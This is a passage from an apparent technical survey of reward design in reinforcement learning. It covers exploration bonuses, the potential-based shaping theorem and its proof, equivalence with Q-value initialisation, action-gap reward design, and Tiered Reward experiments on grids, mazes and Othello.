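steps. C(s, a) is the number of times the learner has to try action a in state s before the bonus becomes small. If the learner knows in advance that every action always has the same result, one try is enough. If it starts with no useful knowledge, the bonus shrinks roughly as 1/√n after n tries, much like an earlier bonus that Strehl and Littman based on simple counts.

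*Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a survey, compares this guarantee with one that Kolter and Ng proved for a bonus proportional to 1/n. Their learner needs fewer steps, but their guarantee is relative to the best Bayesian learner, while the variance-based guarantee is relative to the best policy for the actual world. Neither result covers a learner that can plan only a few steps ahead. Sorg adds that the weights in the theorems are usually much larger than those that work best in practice.

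Sorg tested the variance bonus in Hunt the Wumpus, a game in which the agent has one life and one arrow to kill a monster in a four-by-four cave with hidden pits. The agent can smell the monster and feel a breeze near a pit, so what it senses in one cell changes what it believes about others. It scores 1 for killing the monster and loses 0.01 on every other step. The average score was 0.508 with the variance bonus, 0.293 and 0.291 with the two count-based bonuses, and 0.266 with no bonus. When Sorg gave a count-based bonus a large weight, the agent spent most of its time on safe actions that taught it nothing, such as turning in circles.

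*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) gives an example of a similar failure, in which an agent can keep a random display running. The agent already knows how random the display is, so watching it reveals nothing about the world. If the scoring period is long enough, a count-based bonus rewards watching the display more than a useful inspection, because the display keeps producing more kinds of observation. Some prediction-based bonuses also reward watching it.

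*Count Counts* (2025) applies a bonus of this kind to language models in reasoning tasks. The extra reward is the standard deviation of the model's value estimate, which measures how uncertain that estimate is. The method filters the bonus and scales it down so that it doesn't outweigh the reward for the final result or encourage aimless exploration.

Some learners don't need a bonus to explore. In experiments in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (2025), agents that only maximised their reward began to seek information. The paper attributes this to memory, environments with regularities worth remembering and, in harder tasks, a long planning horizon. This fits Sorg's comparison, in which a less limited agent has less to gain from a designed reward. Memory can also affect which bonus is suitable. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural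 Memory* (2026) argues that bonuses for novelty within an episode are closely tied to the learner's memory, since in simple navigation tasks one such bonus is roughly a count of the positions the learner has visited.

### Why not improve the agent instead?

In the foraging world, a planner that looks 8 steps ahead needs no designed reward. In the hidden-food world, a learner that remembers where it has been does better than one that relies on the best designed reward instead. The designer could therefore work on improving the agent rather than the reward.

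Sorg replies that choosing a reward is already a general way to design an agent. If a planner chooses actions with probabilities that depend on their values, then for any policy there is a reward that makes the planner follow it. The simplest example for a fixed policy is a reward of 0 for the policy's action and −1 for any other. A planner that always takes the highest-valued action then follows the policy at any depth of 1 or more, even if its model is wrong. The designer can also specify much less, by rewarding only the goal and leaving the agent to find a way there, or choose a reward between these two extremes.

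This answers the worry that rewards are too narrow a tool. But to write the 0-and-−1 reward, the designer must already know the right action in every state, and so could program the policy directly. Sorg's stronger argument is that an agent with a designed reward uses its model of a new map to make new plans, while a fixed policy doesn't adjust. The learner made new plans in this way when Sorg moved it from the Dark Room to the world with the fan.

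In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) compared improving the reward with changing how finely the learner represents its state. They trained a Q-learner, which divided each joint's angle and speed into bins, to swing the tip of a two-part arm above a line as quickly as possible. The objective reward was −1 per step, and the best designed reward was about −0.1 plus the height of the tip. The designed reward sped up learning at every resolution except the coarsest, where the learner couldn't use the information about height. From many starting resolutions, the designer could gain more by improving the reward than by changing the number of bins.

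These comparisons also leave out the work of finding the reward, and Sorg adds that computing a complicated reward at every step takes time and memory that the agent could otherwise use. *Strong Mitigation* (Bratman, Singh and colleagues, 2012) therefore compared two agents with the same computing time per decision. One spent all of it planning with the objective reward, while the other planned less deeply and used the rest to search for a better reward as it acted.

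In a small foraging world, the agent that searched for rewards did better than the one that planned with the objective reward when they had less than about 0.22 milliseconds per decision. With more time, deeper planning with the objective reward did better, and at a depth of 11 it was optimal. In the board game Othello, searching for a reward nearly doubled the time per move for a given amount of planning, but the agent that did so still won more often than the one that only planned when both had the same time per move. In a simulated taxi task, an agent that learned which reward to use in each situation did much better than ordinary planning when time per decision was short and it had a correct model of the task. It did poorly when it had to learn the model as well. Bratman and colleagues suggest that the planner's behaviour kept changing as its model improved, which may have misled the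 part of the agent that chose its rewards.

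## How far can a reward be changed without changing the best behaviour?

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but didn't punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. On each lap it collected reward while heading towards the goal and lost nothing on the way back.

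In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) illustrates the problem with a short track. Each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and the designer adds a bonus of 3 for every step in the right direction. A step forward and a step back now give a total of 2 − 1 = 1. Without discounting, an agent that repeats these two steps for ever collects unlimited reward, while the goal gives its reward only once. If the designer also subtracts 3 for each step back, the two steps total −2, as they did before the bonus.

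### Rewards that cancel out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a general rule. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, and adds the following to the reward for moving from s to s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is *potential-based shaping*. On Klassen's track, the potential rises by 3 with each step towards the goal. Ng and colleagues proved that the shaped reward and the original reward always have the same optimal policies, a property called *invariance*.

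The proof is short. Suppose a run passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The added rewards contribute this much to its discounted return over T steps:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γᵀ⁻¹[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_T₋₁)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so only the terms for the first and last states remain. If the run never ends, the last term shrinks to zero, provided that γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. If the run stops at a goal, the designer makes the last term zero by setting the goal's potential to zero. In both cases, shaping changes the return by −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the learner started.

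The value of every policy therefore falls by the same amount in a given state, and so does every action value:

V′(s) = V(s) − Φ(s) and Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

This holds for bad policies as well as good ones, so, as Klassen notes, a policy that is nearly optimal under the shaped reward is also nearly optimal under the original. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) states that the potential must be bounded but can otherwise be arbitrary. According to *Reward Shaping*, a set of course notes, Devlin and Kudenko extended the theorem in 2012 to potentials that change during training.

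Designers can easily overlook that the potential must be 0 at the goal. Adding a constant c to every reward is potential-based shaping with Φ = −c/(1 − γ) in every state, provided that the run never ends. On the five-by-five grid, the run ends at the goal. With c = 0.2 and γ = 0.9, the potential is −2 in every other state, so the correct shaping reward for the final step is 2. If the designer adds only 0.2 for that step too, most of the shaping reward is missing, which is why the learner prefers wandering to reaching the goal.

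Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If an added reward isn't potential-based, there is some task, with its own transition probabilities and objective reward, in which it makes a suboptimal policy look best. That task may not be the designer's. For example, the bonus of 0.1 for each step nearer the goal on the grid, with a penalty of 0.1 for each step away, isn't potential-based when γ = 0.9, because a penalty that comes one step later counts for only 0.09. It does no harm there, since the shortest route is still best. But a designer who knows nothing about the environment can be sure of preserving the best behaviour only by adding potential-based rewards or multiplying all the rewards by a positive number. *Reward Shaping* adds that the converse assumes "complete" transition dynamics, a condition about which moves between states are possible, and that Jenner and colleagues proved a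 similar result in 2022 from weaker assumptions.

### The ideal potential

Invariance leaves the designer free to choose any potential, and some choices help the learner far more than others. The best value function, V*, is a particularly good one. Take a corridor of three states before a goal worth 1, with a discount factor of 0.9. The values of the three states are 0.81, 0.9 and 1. With these as potentials and 0 for the goal, the shaped rewards are:

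| State | Potential | Step towards the goal | Step back |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.81 | 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0 | 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.81 = −0.081 |
| Middle | 0.9 | 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0 | 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.171 |
| Last | 1 | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 | 0.9 × 0.9 − 1 = −0.19 |

A step back from the first state hits the end wall and leaves the learner where it was. Every step towards the goal, including the one that reaches it, earns a reward of 0, and any other step is penalised immediately.

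The same thing happens in any task. When the potential is V*, the expected shaped reward for action a in state s is

E[ r + γV*(s′) ] − V*(s) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s)

This quantity is the *advantage* of the action. It is zero for the best action and negative for any worse one, and it accounts for all the action's later consequences. A learner that considers only its next reward therefore acts optimally once it knows the average reward for each action.

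A Q-learner benefits too. Suppose its table starts at zero and its learning rate is 0.1. The first time it steps back from the last state, the entry for that action drops to −0.019, while the entry for the correct action stays at 0 however often the learner takes it. The learner needs to try each wrong action only once in each state to rate it below the correct one, and it can do this before it ever reaches the goal. If the outcomes of actions are random, single rewards scatter around the advantage, so the learner needs more tries to tell a good action from a bad one, but it still doesn't have to wait for distant results.

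### A head start in the table

For many learners, the designer can get the same effect as shaping without changing the reward. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares two Q-learners. One starts with Q-values Q₀(s, a) and receives the shaping reward in addition to the original reward. The other starts with Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s) and receives only the original reward. If both go through the same sequence of experiences, every update changes their Q-values by the same amount.

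To see why, write ΔQ for the total change in an entry since the start. The first learner's update is proportional to

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ maxᵦ [ Q₀(s′, b) + ΔQ(s′, b) ] − Q₀(s, a) − ΔQ(s, a)

The second learner gets no shaping reward, but its entries for s′ are all higher by Φ(s′) and its entry for the current action is higher by Φ(s). When it subtracts its old entry from its new estimate, the same two terms appear. So if the two learners' changes have matched so far, they also match after this step.

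The two tables always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. The learners will therefore choose actions with the same probabilities, as long as those probabilities depend only on the differences between entries. Most common rules for choosing actions meet this condition, including the rule of taking the highest-valued action and occasionally a random one. Wiewiora says the result also holds for Sarsa, the algorithm Randløv and Alstrøm used, and for related methods.

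When the states fit in a table, Wiewiora advises simply setting the table's initial values to the potential. In the corridor, both entries for each state would start at that state's potential, which is 0.81, 0.9 or 1. If the states vary continuously, there is no table to fill in, so shaping may still be useful.

The equivalence also explains why adding a constant to every reward affects a Q-learner's early exploration. With Sorg's c of −0.05, the potential is 5 in every state, so the learner behaves as if every value in its table had started at 5 instead of 0. Whatever it tries first does worse than that starting value, so the learner lowers its estimate and tries something else.

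A bad potential can make learning much slower. Wiewiora cites earlier work on tasks where the agent has to reach a goal. If the initial values are too low, the agent may take time exponential in the number of states and actions to find the goal. In a deterministic environment, values that are too high keep that time polynomial. The theorem of Ng and colleagues still holds with a bad potential, but it concerns which policy is best in the end, and the agent may not have enough time to learn that policy.

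The corridor shows how setting a potential too low differs from setting it too high. If the designer gives the last state a potential of 0.5 instead of 1, stepping into it from the middle state earns 0.45 − 0.9 = −0.45, which is worse than the −0.171 for stepping back. A learner that maximises only its next reward will never reach the goal, and a Q-learner will turn back a few times before it tries the last state again. If the designer gives the last state 1.5, stepping into it earns 0.45, so the learner goes in. Both actions there score below zero, but going on to the goal still scores higher (−0.5) than going back (−0.69).

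### Potentials that are only roughly right

Using the ideal potential, V*, is circular because V* is what the learner is trying to find. A designer who already knew V* could copy it into the learner's table. Shaping is useful only if a rough guess at V* also helps.

In a simple grid, the value of each cell is easy to guess. Klassen describes a test by Ng and colleagues in which each step gives a reward of −1, and a move goes in the intended direction 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. Ng and colleagues estimated a cell's value as minus its distance from the goal divided by 0.8, so a cell eight steps away has a potential of −10. They also tried half this potential, which errs on the high side. In a harder version, the agent had to pick up four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. The potential there was −t(5 − n − 0.5)/5, where n is the number of subgoals completed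 and t is a rough estimate of the steps needed to reach the goal. After two flags, this is −t/2. A designer has to understand the task to write either formula, but doesn't have to solve it.

Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, worked out how much such a guess can save. They assume that the designer has an approximate value function Ṽ that is right to within a factor β:

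Ṽ(s) ≤ V*(s) ≤ βṼ(s)

Gupta and colleagues modify UCBVI, an algorithm that estimates transition probabilities from experience, adds an exploration bonus that shrinks roughly as 1/√N after N tries, and plans with the result. They make the bonus proportional to Ṽ instead of H, the number of steps in a run, and cap the estimated value of each state s at βṼ(s).

The smaller bonus matters most in long tasks with little reward. In a run of 100 steps that can earn at most a single reward of 1, no state is worth more than 1. With β = 2, a factor of 100 in the bound on the learner's losses shrinks to at most 2. The cap on values also lets the learner ignore whole regions. If a corridor can't be worth more than 0.2 and the learner knows a route worth 0.5, it has no reason to explore the corridor. Gupta and colleagues illustrate this with a maze in which the agent starts in the middle. Without guidance,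 it has to explore nearly the whole maze, but with a good Ṽ it can ignore the half that doesn't contain the goal.

The result concerns *regret*, the total amount by which the learner falls short of the best policy over T runs. In simplified form, with probability at least 1 − δ,

Regret(T) = O( B(Ṽ, M) log(T/δ) + Regret_UCBVI(S_remain, A, T) )

S_remain is the set of states that Ṽ was not good enough to rule out, and A is the set of actions. The first term is the regret from ruling out the other states. It depends on the task M and the quality of Ṽ, and grows only with the logarithm of T. The second term is the usual bound for UCBVI, applied to S_remain alone, and it grows with √T. This term is much smaller than it would be without shaping if Ṽ rules out most of the states, but no smaller if Ṽ rules out none.

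This use of prior knowledge differs from that of Ng and colleagues. Ṽ enters through a fading bonus and a cap inside the algorithm, so changing only the reward of an ordinary Q-learner would not give the same guarantee. Gupta and colleagues also say that potential-based shaping is seldom used in practice. In most applications, designers craft rewards by hand and accept the risk of changing the best policy.

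The analysis takes Ṽ as given, but Reboul and Halconruy (2025), in *Learning Upper–Lower Value Envelopes to Shape Online RL*, learn it from a batch of recorded runs. Their method computes an upper bound U and a lower bound W on the value of each state, and all these bounds hold simultaneously with high probability. A second learner then explores the same environment with U as its cap and a bonus that depends partly on the gap between U and W. Their bound on this learner's regret depends on the widest gap and on the overall range of the two bounds. More data can narrow the gap, but the range can't shrink below the range of V*. In small tabular tasks, they report much lower regret than with UCBVI or the method of Gupta and colleagues.

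The agent that recorded the data must have visited every state with some minimum probability, which is a strong assumption in tasks where the goal is hard to find. The method avoids the circularity by having this earlier agent do part of the exploration. This makes sense if the earlier data already exists or is easy to collect. The second learner receives only the bounds, so the records can remain private.

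*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) stays closer to the original theorem. It also takes potentials from recorded data, and adds them to the reward of a Q-learner whose table starts at zero. The learner's bonuses and caps also depend on the potential. The paper proves that learning becomes more efficient if the potential is at least V* in every state but no more than H. By Wiewiora's equivalence, such a learner is like one whose table starts too high, so the condition agrees with the corridor example. If the potential is too high everywhere, the learner will try some actions that turn out worse than it estimated, but if the potential is too low, the learner may stop exploring.

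When such bounds aren't available, the ideal potential can still guide the design of a reward. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Terorem Proving via Lean* (2026) uses it this way for proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. The value stays high until the first error in a proof, then drops sharply. Shaping with this value would therefore give positive rewards before the first error, a negative reward at the error and zero after it. The true value isn't available in training, so the paper uses the construction only as a model for a good single-step reward and claims no guarantee of optimality.

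On large systems, the practical gain from potential-based shaping may be small. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compares it with ordinary shaping rewards on a simulated humanoid robot and finds that it speeds up learning only marginally, but is much less sensitive to how heavily the designer weights the shaping terms. The theorem would lead us to expect this lower sensitivity, because multiplying a potential by ten gives another potential and leaves the best policy unchanged, while making another kind of bonus ten times larger can lead the agent to pursue the bonus instead of the task.

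*Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) lists invariance, interpretability and informativeness as three desirable properties of a reward. A teacher who allows only a few non-zero rewards, to make the reward easier to read, may have to accept a weaker form of invariance.

### When the best shaping reward is not the best reward

The theorem of Ng and colleagues compares the policies that are optimal under two rewards, but a bounded agent may never find an optimal policy for either reward. Sorg therefore asked whether a designer who considers only potential-based rewards could miss a better reward.

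The Fish-or-Bait experiment gives limited evidence of this. The task has no terminal state, so adding a constant to the objective reward is potential-based shaping with a constant potential. Sorg compared the optimal reward with objective rewards shifted in this way, and the optimal reward beat the best of them at every horizon. Sorg did not test potentials that vary with the learner's location or with whether it is carrying a worm, and these might have done better.

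For one kind of agent, potentials are all the designer needs. Consider a planner with an accurate model that examines every possible outcome up to H steps ahead and ignores what comes later. The telescoping sum now stops early, and the potential changes the planner's estimate of a plan by

γᴴΦ(s_H) − Φ(s₀)

The second term is the same for all plans. The first adds a value for the state in which the plan ends. Chess programs have done this since Claude Shannon proposed it in 1950, searching a few moves ahead and then scoring the resulting position. Sorg points out that shaping and scoring the final state are equivalent in this sense. If Φ is V*, the added term exactly accounts for everything beyond the planner's range, so even a planner that looks one step ahead acts optimally and no other reward can do better.

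Most planners can't examine every outcome. Sparse Sampling tries each action a fixed number of times in a simulated model and averages the results. UCT, which many game-playing programs have used, simulates complete sequences of moves and gradually concentrates on those that have gone well. Both make errors throughout planning. A small sample may include an unlucky outcome, and UCT's early simulations contain many bad moves, which lower its estimates of good plans that begin the same way.

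Potential-based shaping can't correct such errors selectively. If two plans have the same start state, end state and number of steps, shaping changes their scores by the same amount, whichever states they visit in between. An unrestricted reward can favour one plan because of a state it passes through.

Sorg tested this in Marble Maze, a five-by-five grid with eight pits that send the agent back to the start. The objective reward is 1 for reaching the goal. While the agent acted, Sorg used the same gradient method to tune either a potential-based reward, with a separate potential for each cell, or an unrestricted reward, with a separate number for every combination of cell, action and next cell. In the first experiment, moves failed 20% of the time and the agent planned by Sparse Sampling with two samples per action. The agent did better with the unrestricted reward at every planning depth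 and came close to optimal behaviour.

An agent that scored the states at the end of its search by their exact values, V*, did better looking one step ahead than three, because the longer search added more sampling error than those values could correct. In a second experiment, where moves never failed, a UCT agent that looked five steps ahead did better with potentials tuned to its own performance than with V*, the ideal potential for a perfect planner.

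The evidence from Othello is weaker. The game has about 10²⁸ possible positions, too many to compute V*. Sorg trained a UCT agent to play black against a fixed opponent that used UCT with the objective reward, which was 1 for a win and 0.5 for a draw. Both kinds of designed reward used the same 64 weights, one for each square. The potential-based reward depended on the change in the board's weighted score, and the other depended on the score after each move.

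When both players looked only two moves ahead, the unrestricted reward had no advantage over potential-based rewards. Sorg expected this, since such a short path leaves little room for errors. At sixteen moves, about a quarter of a game, the unrestricted reward beat every potential-based reward tested. At thirty-two moves, the best reward of each kind did about equally well. Sorg suggests that 100 simulations per move were too few to plan that far ahead, so that the errors became too large for either kind of reward to correct.

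The unrestricted reward did better in one of the three Othello comparisons and consistently did better in the maze. The maze is tiny, but there the unrestricted set includes all the potential-based rewards, so it could have done worse only if the tuning had failed. However, Sorg tuned the unrestricted rewards to one agent's sampling errors, and the theorem of Ng and colleagues does not guarantee that they have the same best policy as the objective reward.

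## What makes one correct reward faster to learn from than another?

In 1991, Steven Whitehead proved that a Q-learner with no knowledge of its world can need a number of steps exponential in the number of states to find the goal for the first time. Other researchers, however, reported good results with the same algorithm. Koenig and Simmons (1993), in *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, traced the difference to how the task was set up. Whitehead had rewarded the learner only at the goal and started its table of values at zero. Changing either choice makes the number of steps polynomial.

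### Rewarding the goal or penalising each step

*Goal-Directed Acting with Incomplete Information* (Koenig, 1997) describes n rooms in a row, with the goal in the last one. The first room has one door, to the second. Each later room has a door to the next room and a door back to the first. If the reward is 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, every entry in the learner's table stays at zero until the learner first reaches the goal, so until then it chooses doors at random. Reaching the goal this way takes 3 · 2ⁿ⁻² − 2 steps on average, which is 46 for six rooms and 786,430 for twenty.

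Suppose the reward is −1 for every step instead. With a learning rate of 1 and no discounting, the update becomes

Q(s, a) ← −1 + maxᵦ Q(s′, b)

Without its minus sign, each entry is now an estimate of the number of steps to the goal. The estimates start at zero, which is as optimistic as possible, and in a deterministic world they never rise above the true distance. The learner always takes the action with the lowest estimate. When a door leads back to the first room, the estimate for that door goes up, so the learner tries the other door on its next visit. In *Exploration with and without a Map*, Koenig and Simmons trace a run through six rooms in which the learner picks the wrong door whenever two look equally good, but still reaches the goal in 21 steps.

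In general, let e be the total number of actions in all the states, and d the largest distance from any state to the goal. In the worst case, the number of steps grows no faster than e × d. For twenty rooms, e × d is 38 × 19 = 722. If there are n states and no two actions in a state lead to the same place, e is at most n² and the bound is cubic in n. Koenig and Simmons show that no algorithm that must discover what each action does can have a better worst-case order than this.

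Koenig also proved that if a learner with the goal reward starts its table at 1/γ instead of 0, it makes exactly the same choices as one with the step penalty. This fits Wiewiora's equivalence between shaping and starting values, because a step penalty is a multiple of the goal reward plus potential-based shaping with a constant potential. So the speed comes from starting values higher than the true ones. *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion about a shaped reward in a related task, where occasional random actions don't help much.

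These proofs cover deterministic worlds, and they count the steps until the learner first reaches the goal, not until it knows the best route. If moves sometimes fail, a few unlucky tries can push an entry below its true value, and a learner that always takes the highest entry may never try that action again. The exponential figure also depends on how the world is connected. Besides the row of rooms, Koenig describes a row of states where two actions lead one step back and only one leads forward. A random walk takes exponential time there too, although a single action can undo any mistake. On a grid or a chain, where every action has its own reverse action, Koenig shows that a random walk takes only polynomial time on average.

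### Action gap and subjective discount

The goal reward and the step penalty are two of the many rewards with the same best policy. Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022), in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, looked for general properties that distinguish those that are faster to learn from. They start from a target policy and call a reward *correct* if its optimal policy is the target policy. To measure learning, they count the steps on which the highest entry in the learner's table belongs to the target action. Total reward would be a misleading measure because a designer could increase it just by choosing larger numbers.

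In their first test, Sowerby and colleagues used a small grid from Russell and Norvig's textbook, with a goal cell and a lava cell. A move goes in the intended direction 80% of the time and slips to each side 10% of the time. They generated about 10 million random reward functions, with a value between −1 and 1 for each state, and about 5,000 (0.05%) were correct. They trained a Q-learner for 10,000 steps on each correct reward, and the number of correct actions differed widely from one reward to another.

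They propose two properties to explain such differences. The *action gap* is the difference in value between the best and second-best actions in a state, and a reward is rated by its smallest gap in any state. If that gap is large, the learner can choose correctly even when its estimates are rough. The *subjective discount* γ̃ is the smallest discount factor for which the target policy is optimal at every discount factor from γ̃ up to the real one, γ. For example, if the right route gives a reward of 1 three steps later than a wrong turn gives 0.3, the right route is better only when the cube of the discount factor is more than 0.3, so γ̃ is about 0.67. The learner still trains with γ. But if γ̃ is low, even someone who cared little about the future would choose the right actions, so the learner depends less on information from distant states. Among the 5,000 correct rewards, those with a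 low subjective discount were usually faster to learn from, though the relationship was loose.

Sowerby and colleagues then used a linear program to design rewards directly. Each reward R(i) belongs to a feature i, such as "lava" or "ordinary cell". D(s, i) is the expected discounted number of visits to feature i from state s under the target policy, and Dₐ(s, i) is the same quantity when the first action is a. The designer can compute both in advance, so the value of every action is a weighted sum of the unknown rewards. The program finds the rewards that make δ as large as possible, subject to

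Σᵢ D(s, i) R(i) ≥ Σᵢ Dₐ(s, i) R(i) + δ

for every state s and every action a other than the target action. The same inequality must hold when γ̃ replaces γ in the visit counts, and every reward must lie between −1 and 1. These are the inequalities of Zhang and Parkes's policy teaching with a margin δ, which is the action gap. The designer runs the program for different values of γ̃ and rejects any reward whose gap is below 0.01.

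The textbook reward for the lava grid is −0.04 for an ordinary cell, +1 for the goal and −1 for lava. The program's reward was −0.0223, +0.6119 and −1, so its lava penalty is about 1.6 times as large as its goal reward. Its subjective discount was close to zero, compared with about 0.55 for the best of the random rewards. Over 100,000 steps, the learner made 88,364 correct choices with the program's reward and 83,666 with the textbook reward, so the program's reward led to about 29% fewer mistakes.

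But when Sowerby and colleagues varied the subjective discount γ̃ on this grid, learning was fastest at an intermediate value, not the lowest. They suggest that this is a form of regularisation, as in earlier work where planning with a shorter horizon protected an agent from errors in its model. The program's constraints may be a simpler explanation. In the second set of inequalities, γ̃ multiplies everything that an action can change, and rewards can't exceed 1, so the action gap has to shrink towards zero as γ̃ does. Past some point, the smaller gap would slow learning more than the lower subjective discount speeds it up.

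### Sixty states in a row

Sowerby and colleagues compared several rewards on a chain of 60 states, where the learner can only move left or right. The learner starts at the left end, the goal is at the right end, and the discount factor is 0.95.

| Reward | Goal | Other states | Smallest action gap | Subjective discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal reward | 1 | 0 | 0.0024 | none |
| Step penalty | 0 | −1 | 0.0485 | 0.9249 |
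| Both | 1 | −1 | 0.0509 | 0.9238 |
| Equal subgoals | 1 | −0.7 at every third state, otherwise −1 | about 0.004 | 0.9510 |
| Rising subgoals | 1 | Higher at each subgoal nearer the goal | at least 0.01 | 0.8232 |
| Dense reward | 1 | A separate negative value for each state | at least 0.01 | 0.2128 |

Learning was much slower with the goal reward than with the step penalty, which performed about as well as the combined reward. These results match the sizes of the gaps, but the gaps probably don't explain them. The smallest gap is at the left end, where a step right is worth 0.95⁵⁹ under the goal reward and a step into the wall is worth 0.95⁶⁰. The step penalty multiplies the value of every state by 20 and then subtracts 20. The multiplication makes the gap 20 times larger, but multiplying all the rewards by 20 would do the same without changing any choice by a learner whose table starts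 at zero. The subtraction does change its choices, because it puts the true values far below the starting zeros. A random walk takes 3,540 steps on average to cross this chain for the first time.

The subjective discount distinguishes the two rewards only through the 0.01 threshold. Going right is the best policy under both rewards at any positive discount factor. The table lists no subjective discount for the goal reward only because its gap is too small to meet the threshold, even at a discount factor of 0.95.

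The two measures are more useful for comparing the subgoal rewards, which are all negative before the goal and so start the learner off optimistically. Equal subgoals made learning slower than the combined reward with no subgoals. A learner that walks towards the goal gets the milder penalty of −0.7 on every third step, while one that shuttles between a subgoal and the next state gets it on every second step. Walking on is better only because it leads to the goal, and near the start of the chain, where the goal is distant, it is only slightly better. With −0.6 at the subgoals instead of −0.7, turning back would be the best policy there, much like circling on Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle.

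When subgoal rewards rise towards the goal, the learner has less reason to turn back, because the next subgoal is worth more than the previous one. Sowerby and colleagues compare this to an annual pay rise. The learner did much better with these rewards than with equal ones.

For the dense reward, the program gave every state its own value, in a zigzag that climbs towards the goal. The rewards don't have to increase at every step, because the learner chooses between the state ahead and the state behind, which are two apart. A steady climb within the allowed range would make each increase tiny. The rewards stay negative until the goal so that the learner gains nothing by stopping on the way. Sowerby and colleagues also tried another dense reward, with an action gap near zero, and it did much worse.

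To write these inequalities, the designer must know the target policy and the probability of every move. A teacher in a small world may know both, and could then also measure how much worse each wrong action is over several short horizons, instead of using one lower discount factor. A designer who knows neither needs a different rule.

### Tiered Reward

Zhou, Sundara Raman and colleagues (2022), in *Tiered Reward*, propose such a rule for tasks with states to reach and states to avoid. Sowerby and Littman were among the authors. In place of a single target policy, they use a preference order over policies. Suppose that goals and obstacles both end the run. Let gᵢ be the probability that a policy reaches a goal at exactly step i, and oᵢ the probability that it hits an obstacle then. Policy A *dominates* policy B if, for every t,

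Σ_{i≤t} gᵢ(A) ≥ Σ_{i≤t} gᵢ(B) and Σ_{i≤t} oᵢ(A) ≤ Σ_{i≤t} oᵢ(B)

and the two policies are not equal throughout. In other words, by any deadline A is at least as likely to have reached a goal and no more likely to have hit an obstacle. A policy that no other policy dominates is *Pareto-optimal*. If one policy reaches the goal more often but also hits more obstacles, neither dominates, and the order expresses no preference between them.

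Sensible-looking rewards often fail this test. On the lava grid with a discount factor of 0.9, a designer might choose −1 for lava, −0.9 for an ordinary cell and 0 for the goal. Wandering forever then gives a total discounted reward of −0.9/(1 − 0.9) = −9, while falling into the lava gives only −1 and ends the run. Zhou and colleagues sampled 1,000 random rewards that ranked lava below ordinary cells and ordinary cells below the goal, and 90.5% of them led to a dominated policy.

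With three tiers of states, they rule this out by requiring

r_obstacle < r_background / (1 − γ) < r_goal

The middle term is the return from wandering in ordinary states forever. To prove that the rule works, they consider the return from a run that reaches the goal at step t. If the run takes one step longer, its return changes by

γᵗ(1 − γ) [ r_background / (1 − γ) − r_goal ]

which is negative, so reaching the goal later is always worse. By the same calculation, hitting an obstacle later is always better. A policy that dominated the optimal one would therefore collect a higher return than the optimal policy, which is impossible.

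With more than three tiers, every reward is zero or negative, and the penalty in each tier must be more than 1/(1 − γ) times the penalty in the tier above. The total discounted penalty for staying in a better tier, however long, is then smaller than the penalty for one step in a worse tier, so the learner moves up as fast as it can and avoids falling back. The designer has to sort the states into tiers but doesn't need to know how likely each move is to succeed.

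The guarantee is weaker than correctness as Sowerby and colleagues define it. Zhou and colleagues show that in the lava grid, a reward with a penalty of 0.1 per step and a reward with no step penalty lead to different Pareto-optimal policies. A designer who cares how much extra risk of lava is acceptable for a faster route still has to choose the reward values accordingly.

Zhou and colleagues compared Tiered Reward with a step penalty plus a goal reward, and with that same reward after potential-based shaping that used the tier rewards as the potential. On the flag-collecting grid of Ng and colleagues, where each flag starts a new tier, a Q-learner learned fastest with Tiered Reward. When the Q-table started at zero, learning was orders of magnitude slower with the shaped reward than with the unshaped one. If a tier has a potential of −100 and γ is 0.9, a step within the tier earns 0.9 ×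 (−100) + 100 = +10 from shaping, or +9 after the step penalty of 1. Actions the learner has already tried therefore look better than untried ones, which are still valued at zero. Starting the table at 100,000 recovered much of the lost speed, but Tiered Reward was still the fastest. The test was unfavourable to shaping because a good potential estimates long-run value, whereas the tier rewards are penalties for single steps. Zhou and colleagues say they don't mean to show that shaping is ineffective.

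Adding tiers made learning faster on four other grids and chains, both for a Q-learner and for R-max, an algorithm that learns a model of the world and plans with it. Some of this gain comes from extra information, because the tiers in the chain and the open grid were based on each state's distance to the goal, which the step penalty leaves out.

### Neural networks and robots

Zhou and colleagues also tested Tiered Reward with PPO, a policy-gradient method, on three small mazes that the agent sees as images. With three tiers, it outperformed the other rewards in all three mazes, although in the four-room maze results varied a lot between runs and the shaped reward was ahead at first. Performance in that maze peaked at five tiers and declined with more. Networks usually train on rewards in a narrow range, so Zhou and colleagues rescaled theirs to lie between −1 and 0. With five tiers and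 a discount factor γ of 0.99, the worst tier then gets −1 and the best tier below the goal gets about −0.000001, which is hard for a network to distinguish from zero. They reduced the problem by training with γ = 0.5, but then a reward ten steps away counts for only a thousandth of its value, which would be a serious handicap in a long task.

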